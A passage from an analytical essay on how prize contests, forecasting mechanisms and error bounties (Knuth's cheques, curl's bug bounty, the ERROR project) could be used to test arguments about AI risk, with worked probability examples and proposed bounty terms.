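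That doesn't help with an error that most reviewers miss. Suppose Ann finds a subtle flaw and thinks Bob has only a 10% chance of noticing it. She can now expect $57 for reporting it and $86 for saying the argument is sound. The mechanism pays reviewers for agreeing, so it rewards accuracy only when the other reviewers are accurate. A critic of an argument for AI risk would be in Ann's position if the other reviewers all believed the argument, and so would a believer if the others were all sceptics.

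Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group working on the same question. If both groups are skilled and expect each other to look for the best answer, the safest strategy for each forecaster is to look for it too. On AI risk, the answer would depend on which group was chosen. After the eight-week collaboration, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If the organisers had paid each side to match the other's median, well-informed sceptics would have written 20% and well-informed concerned participants 0.12%.

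Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a self-resolving prediction market in 2023. Traders give their probabilities one after another, and after each trade a random draw decides whether the market closes. The market then uses the last trader's probability in place of the real outcome, and pays most of the earlier traders according to how close they came to it. The last trader's estimate should be the best informed, because they have seen every earlier forecast and also have some information of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains appreciably by lying if the others are honest.

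The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. That may be true of people estimating the effect of a public health policy, but it isn't true of the sceptics and the concerned group, who read much of the same material and still ended up with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. If both groups traded in the market, each trader would have to guess which group the last person to trade will come from.

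### When the checkable question replaces the disputed one

If Colbourn is alive in January 2028, Grilo will have won their bet and Colbourn will owe €20,000. Suppose an onlooker had given equal weight to two views, one that AI had a 60% chance of causing human extinction by then and another that the chance was practically zero. Survival had a 40% chance on the first view and was nearly certain on the second, so the onlooker should now give the first view a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29%. But someone undecided between extinction in the 2030s and no extinction at all would learn nothing, because Colbourn would be alive in January 2028 on either view. Colbourn would have preferred a deadline five years away but accepted an earlier one to get the bet made.

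A result supports a premise only to the extent that the result is more likely if the premise is true than if it is false. The claim that it is more likely is another premise, often as disputed as the first. A believer might say that a doubling of research speed makes catastrophe more probable because there will be less time to prepare. A sceptic might answer that the same AI systems will also speed up safety research. Confirming METR's figure would not help resolve their disagreement.

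People can reduce this problem by writing down what a result would change before they know the result. In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did so in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about one of its models. He took "4x" to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely, but wrote that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he came to believe it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also forecast an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so readers of METR's assessment could see that the speed-up had exceeded his expectations. But his commitment was about when powerful AI would arrive, and anyone who wants to use the speed-up as evidence about catastrophe would also have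 to write down how much it should change their estimate of that risk.

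## What do contests pay for when nobody can verify the entry?

Greenblatt wrote down what would change his mind, but he didn't offer money to anyone who changed it. Two foundations have offered money for arguments that would change their own staff's beliefs about AI. Neither required an entry to identify an error that an outsider could confirm.

### A price list for changing one's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for three claims and offered prizes for analysis that changed those probabilities enough. The claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the fund meant roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace people in any job.

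| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

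The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. It promised at least six prizes in all, the smallest worth $15,000.

These shifts are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. At 3% the odds are 0.031, lower by a factor of 5.7, and at 75% they are 3, higher by a factor of 17. By Bayes's rule, new evidence justifies such a shift only if it is that many times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A pessimist therefore needed a factor three times as large as an optimist did to win the same $1.5 million.

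The table's terms are exact, but they refer to the opinion of one person, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund. He meant the probabilities as betting odds that he would consider fair. If an essay had moved him from 15% to 6%, only he would have known. The fund also kept full discretion over the awards, allowed no appeals and said it would not explain individual decisions. It did not plan to read every entry, and expected any essay that won a large prize to have first attracted the attention of readers it trusted.

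The fund acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that this was a mistake. As a check, the company Good Judgment was to choose a jury of superforecasters to review some of the popular entries independently. If the jurors thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

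That safeguard is real but partial. An entrant who had earned $1.5 million might receive less than a seventh of it. And a juror who already put the risk below 1%, as the sceptics in the eight-week collaboration did, could not be moved from 15% to 3% by any sceptical essay, so they would have to guess how far it should have moved someone else.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, more than a month before the contest deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. The fund had hoped to learn whether experts who dismissed the case for AI risk could readily explain its errors if offered money, and the collapse ended that test early. Some of the work remains on LessWrong, where the *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page collects posts tagged for the contest, including Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

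### The 2023 contest

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's prize, partly to get people to publish work they had started for that prize. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe.

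The contest had no thresholds. Open Philanthropy promised two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000. This removed one problem with the earlier offer, in which the sponsor owed $1.5 million only if it admitted to a change of mind, and so could save that money by not admitting it. A sponsor that has to give away $225,000 in any case saves nothing by rejecting a good essay. Outsiders can verify that Open Philanthropy awarded six prizes, but not that it chose the right six essays.

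Judges scored each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. How much it changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the 总score, and how much it clarified the underlying concepts counted for 33%. Suppose an essay proved that a well-known paper misquotes its source, but no judge had relied on the quotation. It would get 0 on the first criterion and at most 3.3 overall. An essay that scored 6 for changing beliefs and 0 for clarifying concepts would get 4.0.

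Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* specify that the judges are its own employees and contractors, and that the sponsor alone decides ties. The conditions that a stranger could check are about other things, such as the date of publication and a minimum length of 500 words. (The rules also contain a checkable error, since they announce two rounds of judging and then describe three.)

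Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of their estimates. The estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. A convincing case for 25% could therefore have raised one judge's estimate and lowered another's, and both changes would have counted in the essay's favour.

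### What the winners disputed

The contest drew 135 submissions, and the prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists the winners. The table classifies each essay by the conclusion in its title.

| Essay | Prize | Subject of the title | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow) | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years | Forecast |
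| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope) | $50,000 | Whether human evolution is a reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outgrow its alignment | Causal |
| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton) | $37,500 | How often training would produce a system that hides its real goals | Causal |
| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff) | $37,500 | How likely catastrophe is, judging by comparable classes of events | Forecast |
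| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen) | $25,000 | Whether training AI to imitate people could lead to catastrophe | Causal |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates) | $25,000 | How uncertainty about each step affects the overall risk | Forecast |

On this classification, three essays mainly concern causal premises and three mainly concern forecasts. None of the titles indicates an arithmetic error, a misread source or a contradiction. Pope's comes closest, because whether evidence supports a claim is sometimes a question of logic. But whether evolution is evidence about AI depends on how closely evolution resembles the training of a neural network, which is a causal question. Any of the six essays might also expose a plain mistake that its title doesn't mention, but this would earn no separate credit under the criteria.

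Prize-winning essays could also contain such mistakes. Bates's essay, for example, uses the wrong average on one reading of its forecasts.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, 1.5 times the amount of a first prize, for its report on the 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute was already due to receive $6.3 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI, because skilled forecasters disagreed with those views. Their disagreement is a reason for the foundation to reconsider even if nobody has found a mistake in its reasoning.

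The judges found some arguments in each winning essay much more compelling than others, and they liked some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. Schukraft could "easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners".

When a reader asked how the results had changed the foundation's thinking, Schukraft replied that the winning entries, taken together, had not changed the judges' views much. This could happen, even though two-thirds of the score was for changing beliefs, because six essays had to win whether or not any of them had much effect. Under the Future Fund's terms, none of the large prizes would have had to be paid if the judges' views had barely moved.

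Some readers nevertheless took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought AI less dangerous, and one was upset that it would change its view at such an urgent time. Schukraft explained that the judges had been looking for challenges to their own views, so the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

### Whose beliefs should count?

David Thorstad, the philosopher who reconstructed Carlsmith's argument with six premises, asked for a broader judging panel soon after the contest opened. In the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement, he wrote that people in effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belongs, tend to have strong and unusual views about AI. He cited a growing consensus among social scientists that like-minded groups deliberate badly, especially when their members are self-selected and talk mostly online. He argued that a foundation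 that wanted to advance knowledge would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the other places with leading outside researchers.

Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and added that the judges might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted essays that would update its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent that thinking. Schukraft also mentioned an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk, apparently the eight-week project described earlier.

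Another commenter supported this answer by supposing that Open Philanthropy put a social conservative on the panel. An essay might then win by appealing to that judge with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, and the foundation would have learned nothing. Thorstad replied that producing arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling is a different aim from producing compelling arguments.

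They were both right about the aim they had in mind. A foundation may spend money to improve its own decisions, and only its staff can report whether an essay has helped. But other people then learn little from the result about whether the essay is correct. An outside panel would be a better guide to that and have less reason to protect the foundation's past spending, although it would still be giving an opinion on premises that nobody can verify.

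The judges gave most of the money to essays more sceptical than they were, so they didn't reject every challenge to their outlook. But Thorstad's concern also covers any good challenges they failed to recognise, and we can't tell from a list of winners how many of those there were.

### Would another panel have agreed?

Nobody had a second panel judge the 135 essays. The closest evidence comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. To build it, they first had to find out how well people agree. They used a model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

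Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's choice between two proposals with the choices of the researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, the choices matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they matched 49% of the time overall, so talking did not help in general, but the figure was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence.

One can work out how accurate such judges would be if one proposal in each pair really were better. Suppose that each judge picks the better one with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

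q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 68% when q is 80%, as it was for Ann and Bob in the peer prediction example, and 53% when q is about 62%. A majority of seven judges who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 75% of the time.

The last figure depends heavily on the judges being independent. If all seven have the same training and expectations about AI, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote may be hardly more accurate than one judge. Shared mistakes also make judges agree more often, so their individual accuracy could be below 62%. This is a good reason to use Thorstad's mixed panel, even for a foundation that cares only about its own decisions.

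Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to help sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A third party could correct both by pointing to the text. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, neither of which a referee could correct. The rest were mostly miscellaneous or due to unclear writing.

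For the test, they kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that experienced researchers would match those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, but only at its maximum reasoning effort, and it matched 48% at low effort. The other models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Sponsors therefore can't yet avoid disputes over judges by using a model instead.

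The 77% figure is probably too high for contests, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a clear winner. A panel choosing six essays from at least 24 finalists will face many closer decisions. But a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Judges who spent a day on each essay might agree more often, at least about what it says.

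They might also agree more if asked a narrower question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that judging an argument about a philosophical question is easier than judging the answer. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Raters scored, among other things, how central the disputed point was to the text and how much the critique weakened it.

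One of the texts is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That critique is mistaken, because reporting a belief does not commit anyone to it. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second between 0.95 and 1.

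That example depends on logic, where one would expect agreement. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting, a system in which people may vote for several candidates. Their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. These cases are encouraging but not strong evidence about panels in general, because one person rated nearly all of the critiques, most of the others rated far fewer, and several of the raters had designed the project together.

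### What an error bounty would miss

The best defence of a judged prize is that some valuable contributions do not correct anyone's error. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is one example, and another would be the first essay to point out that investors would behave differently if they expected AI to transform the economy. An error bounty would pay nothing for that essay, however useful it was, because people who had never thought about investors would not have made an error for a referee to mark.

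Schukraft and Favaloro explicitly allowed for such work. An essay could succeed by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without moving the central estimate. For example, a judge who was fairly sure the risk was near 10% might come to think it is either tiny or very large. An essay could also succeed by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, which would show what research to do next even if nobody's estimate changed.

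Judges can also consider how important a criticism is, whereas a flat fee pays the same for every error. Both contests were open to arguments that AI is more dangerous than the sponsor thinks, while an offer to pay for refutations attracts criticism from only one side.

*Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced a later contest, offering about $200,000 from the Future of Life Foundation for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions. The size of each award was again to depend on "how much an entry moves us". But the judges had more to check because they were assessing methods rather than conclusions, so they did not need to know the right answer to any of the disputes.

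The foundation's *Judging Criteria* include seven headings, and a judge can partly test several of them, including whether a method helps a thoughtful person reason better than an ordinary AI research tool does on the same question, whether a second team could extend the results, and whether the method works on new cases. According to the notes, judges should try a tool on a question of their own instead of only reading about it. Two judges who did this could still disagree about how much better the tool was, and the prize tiers are explicitly at the judges' discretion. But they would have the same output to examine, whereas the 2023 judges had only their own reactions to compare.

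One of the contest's three test cases was itself a judged dispute. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, the founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller held a $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19. After more than 15 hours of argument, two judges with relevant doctorates both decided that the virus had come from animals and not from a laboratory. Their decision determined who won the money but did not end the argument over the virus's origin. Six analyses of the same evidence gave answers that differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude, and Rootclaim thinks it lost partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more.

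## What should the terms of a bounty for refuting an AI-risk argument say?

An error bounty depends less on a judge's taste than a contest does, because it pays only for mistakes that someone else can confirm. Textbook authors, software projects and a group of psychologists have run such bounties. Their experience shows which terms matter and how AI has recently changed how much work checking takes.

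### Bounties that already pay for errors

The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56 (256 cents, or one "hexadecimal dollar") to the first person who finds each error in his books. *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00* (2019), by a reader who found three errors, gives Knuth's definition of an error as anything "technically, historically, typographically, or politically incorrect". Knuth therefore pays as much for a misprint as for a faulty proof. He wrote more than $20,000 in cheques between 1981 and 2009, according to Futility Closet's *Finders’ Fees* (2009), but people mostly frame them. Knuth's *Recent News* page reported in 2008 that recipients had cashed only 9 of the last 275.

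Knuth decides for himself whether a report is correct. Readers can accept this because refusing a valid report would save him only $2.56 and could damage his reputation. A sponsor who could save $10,000 by refusing would need more supervision.

In 2019, curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, began offering a bounty for security flaws. By September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team. Only a small fraction of the reports described a real vulnerability, and some were fiction written by AI. One of these, shown in Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function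 that doesn't exist and described a crash that never happened.

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". A month later, the flood of such reports had mostly stopped, but *curl security moves again* (2026) notes that the project had also changed the website where people sent reports, which may have been part of the reason.

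The reports later resumed, even though the project no longer paid for them. At one point in October 2026 it received about ten a day, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. By then, almost none were invented. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the new reports are usually accurate but far too long, and often include a short program that reproduces the problem. The maintainers were still overloaded, because accurate reports also take time to check.

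Knuth ran into the same difficulty when readers with language models were sending him error reports on his books faster than he could read them. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already submitted. In *Moratorium*, he announces that he will not look at reports submitted after November 25, 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question.

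The closest model for a bounty on arguments is ERROR, which Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024 to check influential psychology papers. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* sets out the payments. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with how serious the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. ERROR needs the authors' consent, partly because only they can provide the data and code. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for 17 of them.

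In the first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a paper by Jan Wessel, including 10% of the earlier studies it surveyed, and found a few miscopied values that didn't affect the results. Wessel told The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. In another review, ERROR (2025) reported a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on regional racial bias and the police's use of lethal force, and recommended that the authors seek a correction. The authors took this well, and colleagues praised them for it.

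ERROR has been slow, though. It planned about 100 reviews in four years but had published four by July 2025, according to *The ERROR project*, a post from that month on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

### Nine terms and the reasons for them

A bounty on an argument for AI risk, or on a sceptic's argument against it, could use these terms:

1. The bounty covers one dated version of the text. Otherwise the author could quietly correct a mistake and then deny that it was there. The author may publish a corrected version at any time, and a sponsor can offer a new bounty on it.
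2. The author numbers the premises and steps, states the conclusion in one sentence and writes down any unstated premises before the bounty opens. Anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding a premise, so a premise that the author adds after seeing a report does not cancel the payment.
3. The author publishes the code and data, and gives the exact passage for every citation. A post that ERROR shared after its review of the policing paper advised researchers to make every step reproducible, from downloading the data to the final analysis.
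4. The sponsor lists the kinds of error that count: wrong sums, code that differs from its description, misread sources, invalid steps and words that change their meaning. Forecasts, causal claims, conceptual premises and value judgements do not count.
5. The critic corrects the error, changes nothing else, and shows what happens to the conclusion. This tests whether the error is load-bearing. The critic can rerun a sum or a program, or delete a deductive step. If the argument is inductive, the author has to specify beforehand which steps it can't do without.
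6. Someone other than the author or the sponsor decides. ERROR rates the severity of errors itself and does not let authors nominate reviewers. For AI risk, the sponsor could appoint one believer and one sceptic, and pay when both confirm the error. If they can't agree, the objection probably wasn't checkable. Both should publish their reasons, so that onlookers can see if one of them is just being stubborn.
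7. The author has 30 days to reply before the decision, and silence doesn't block a payment. The reply protects authors from mistaken critics, such as titotal, who accused the *AI 2027* forecasters of omitting numbers that were in their write-up.
8. The first complete report of an error earns the reward, and later reporters get a mention. Two reports count as duplicates if the same correction would deal with both. The sponsor keeps a public list of known errors, which saves critics' time too. The author of *My Knuth reward check* (2011) found a blatant error in an appendix, only to see it in Knuth's published list.
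9. The payment depends on how much the error affects the conclusion. At a flat rate like AI Futures Project's $100, a mislabelled graph earns as much as a bug that moves a forecast by nine months.

Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, uses several of these terms for his own research. His *Bug Bounty Program* pays €400 for a coding error that changes a paper's main conclusion, €50 for one that changes a number but no conclusion, and a beer for a typo. A missing citation can be a serious fault, but it also earns only a beer because people can argue endlessly about whether an author should have cited something. Arslan keeps the payments small so neither side is tempted to bargain. He gives himself two months to pay or explain why the report is wrong. But he judges his own errors, which would be harder to accept if an author had spent years defending the disputed conclusion.

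### Three submissions

Suppose an author publishes this argument, in which each probability assumes that the earlier lines are true:

1. There is a 60% chance that by 2040 companies will run AI agents that plan better than any human organisation.
2. There is a 30% chance that at least one of these agents will have a goal its developers did not intend.
3. More power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so any agent with an unintended goal will try to take permanent control from people.
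4. There is a 50% chance that such an attempt will succeed.
5. The chance that AI takes permanent control from people is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 18%.

The sponsor offers $50 for an error that barely affects the conclusion, $500 for one that changes the final probability by at least a quarter of its value, and $2,000 for one that leaves the conclusion without support.

Dana points out that 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.09. The author multiplied the first two numbers and forgot the third. Correcting this halves the result to 9%, so Dana gets $500. The believer and the sceptic can both check the correction with a calculator in about a minute.

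Omar objects to line 3. He describes an agent whose developers wanted it to book the cheapest flights but which actually prefers the shortest ones. More power would help the agent get short flights, but it doesn't try to take over because it also cares about obeying the law. In this case the first half of line 3 is true and the second half is false, so the step is invalid. The author replies that very capable agents would not be held back by such scruples. This may be right, but the text did not include that premise. Without the step, the argument gives no basis for estimating how likely an agent is to attempt a takeover, so the 18% is unsupported and Omar gets $2,000.

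Ruth sends ten careful pages arguing that the 60% in line 1 should be 20%. She may well be right, but the believer and the sceptic have no procedure for deciding. She gets nothing, and the sponsor should record her objection as "outside the bounty" rather than "rejected", because nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the author had cited a survey for the 60% and Ruth had shown that the survey gave 40%, she would have had a checkable objection. Correcting the figure would reduce the product by a third, which is enough for $500.

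The adjudicators assess every report against the original text. If they used a version with Omar's correction, there would be no final probability left for Dana to halve, and she would lose her reward because someone else had found a bigger error.

Paying Omar the $2,000 does not show that AI is safe, because the author can publish a second version of the argument in which line 3 gives a 40% chance that such an agent would attempt a takeover. The result is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.6%. This version has no invalid step, but it adds a number that people can dispute.

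### What the bounty would cost

Suppose a sponsor receives N submissions, a share q of them are correct and new, each costs c to check, and each successful one earns b on average. The sponsor pays for checking all N and rewards qN of them, so the total is

Nc + qNb = N(c + qb).

If checking each submission costs c, each successful one earns a reward of b, and a fraction q succeed, then the average cost per error found is c/q + b. When most submissions are wrong, q is small and checking can cost far more than the rewards.

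The figures in the table are invented, and the average reward is $500. In the last two rows, AI reduces the cost of checking a submission about sums, code or citations to $10. A quarter of submissions still need $100 of human time because they concern the logic or the meaning of a word. The average cost of checking a submission is therefore 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $100 = $32.50.

| Situation | N | q | c | Checking | Rewards | Total | Per error found |
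|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the reports | 40 | 25% | $100 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $900 |
| AI writes many poor reports | 400 | 5% | $100 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| AI also helps to check them | 400 | 5% | $32.50 | $13,000 | $10,000 | $23,000 | $1,150 |
| AI writes many good reports | 400 | 50% | $32.50 | $13,000 | $100,000 | $113,000 | $565 |

The second row resembles curl's situation before it ended its bounty. In the last row, errors are cheap to find, but the sponsor may run out of money, so the terms need a limit on total spending. A short argument could hardly contain 200 separate errors, but a long report with code and hundreds of citations might. If a short argument drew many accurate reports, most would be duplicates, as Knuth found, and q would fall again. A program that compares each report with the list of known errors would then save more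 than a better proof checker would.

AI checkers also raise false alarms, as Bianchi and colleagues' did, so a person should confirm an error before the sponsor pays for it. Paying carelessly would attract more wrong reports. If hurried adjudicators accept 2% of wrong reports at $500 each, a wrong report earns $10 on average, which may be more than it costs to generate. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a similar cycle at scientific journals, where too many submissions make reviewing less accurate, which encourages more authors to take a chance on submitting.

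A deposit would discourage hopeless submissions. Suppose a critic pays d with each report and gets it back if the report is correct. If p is the chance of success and writing the report costs nothing, submitting is worthwhile only when

pb > (1 − p)d, so p > d / (b + d).

With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit, p has to exceed 50/550, or about 9%. The deposit could also put off a student with a good objection and little money, so the sponsor might waive it on a person's first report. Another option is to limit how many submissions each person can make. Arslan lets one person claim at most five items, and curl now allows each contributor only two open code proposals at a time. Neither a deposit nor a smaller reward would do much to deter people who report errors for the prestige, as most of Knuth's readers seem to.

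### Trivial errors

The most common complaint about error bounties is that small mistakes crowd out important ones. Software projects have plenty of evidence for this. Over the last few years, curl's team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as below high severity (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, and the service had rated 44 of them low and one medium (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Many recent reports to curl involve strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. An AI model could similarly produce dozens of correct but trivial reports about an essay on AI risk, such as reports of wrong page numbers.

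Paying critics according to how much an error changes the conclusion helps, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. So the sponsor should require critics to show the corrected result, and should set the payment thresholds in advance. The sponsor can also follow curl's example and send minor errors to a public page, where anyone can help deal with them.

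An open bounty is a poor way to get someone to spend a month looking for a subtle fault, because they may find nothing or someone else may report it first. ERROR avoids this problem by choosing one reviewer for each paper and paying them a fee whatever the outcome. It therefore has one report to assess instead of hundreds, and the reviewer has less reason to inflate small errors. A sponsor could offer an open bounty for mistakes that are quick to check and also pay a reviewer to check the logic and the most important sources.

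### Vague authors

Authors may stop making precise claims if those claims can lose them money or embarrass them. In the example, Omar won because the author wrote in line 3 that any such agent "will" try to take control. If the author had written "may well", a single counterexample would not have refuted the step. An author can also avoid arithmetic errors by concluding only that the risk is "significant" instead of giving a number.

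One remedy is for a foundation to pay the rewards instead of the author. It could also pay authors to take part, as ERROR does, though ERROR's second 250 francs gives an author some reason to argue that a serious error is minor. A text that doesn't meet the terms would get no bounty, and readers could see which authors had been willing to number their premises. But the authors who agree may be those who are already careful. ERROR had 17 acceptances out of 134, so the papers it reviews may not be typical.

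The sponsor could instead write its own reconstruction of a famous argument and offer a bounty for refuting it. The sponsor wouldn't need anyone's consent, but if somebody refuted the reconstruction, the original author could disown it.

### Bounties nobody claims

An unclaimed bounty may mean that there is no error, that nobody looked hard, or that the error is difficult to find. Stenberg reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that engineers at the security company Aisle, helped by AI tools, found 35 more vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, even though its code was already among the most heavily checked in the world. After ERROR's review, Wessel calculated a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error.

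How reassuring an unclaimed bounty should be depends on how likely it was to expose an error. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an argument contains a serious checkable error, and that a bounty would find such an error 60% of the time. If nobody claims it, the chance of an error falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If the bounty would find an error 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. A sponsor could estimate the detection rate by planting a few mistakes in the text, paying for them like any others, and counting how many of them people find. Planted mistakes are probably easier to spot than real ones, so this estimate would be too high. The sponsor should also publish every report, including the wrong ones, as curl does, and ask people who checked the argument and found nothing to record what they looked at.

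None of this tests the premises the bounty excludes. If nobody had found a fault in the second version of the example, the author could fairly announce that twelve people had checked the arithmetic and the logic. But all four probabilities would be as doubtful as before, and the announcement should mention that nobody could have won money by disputing them.
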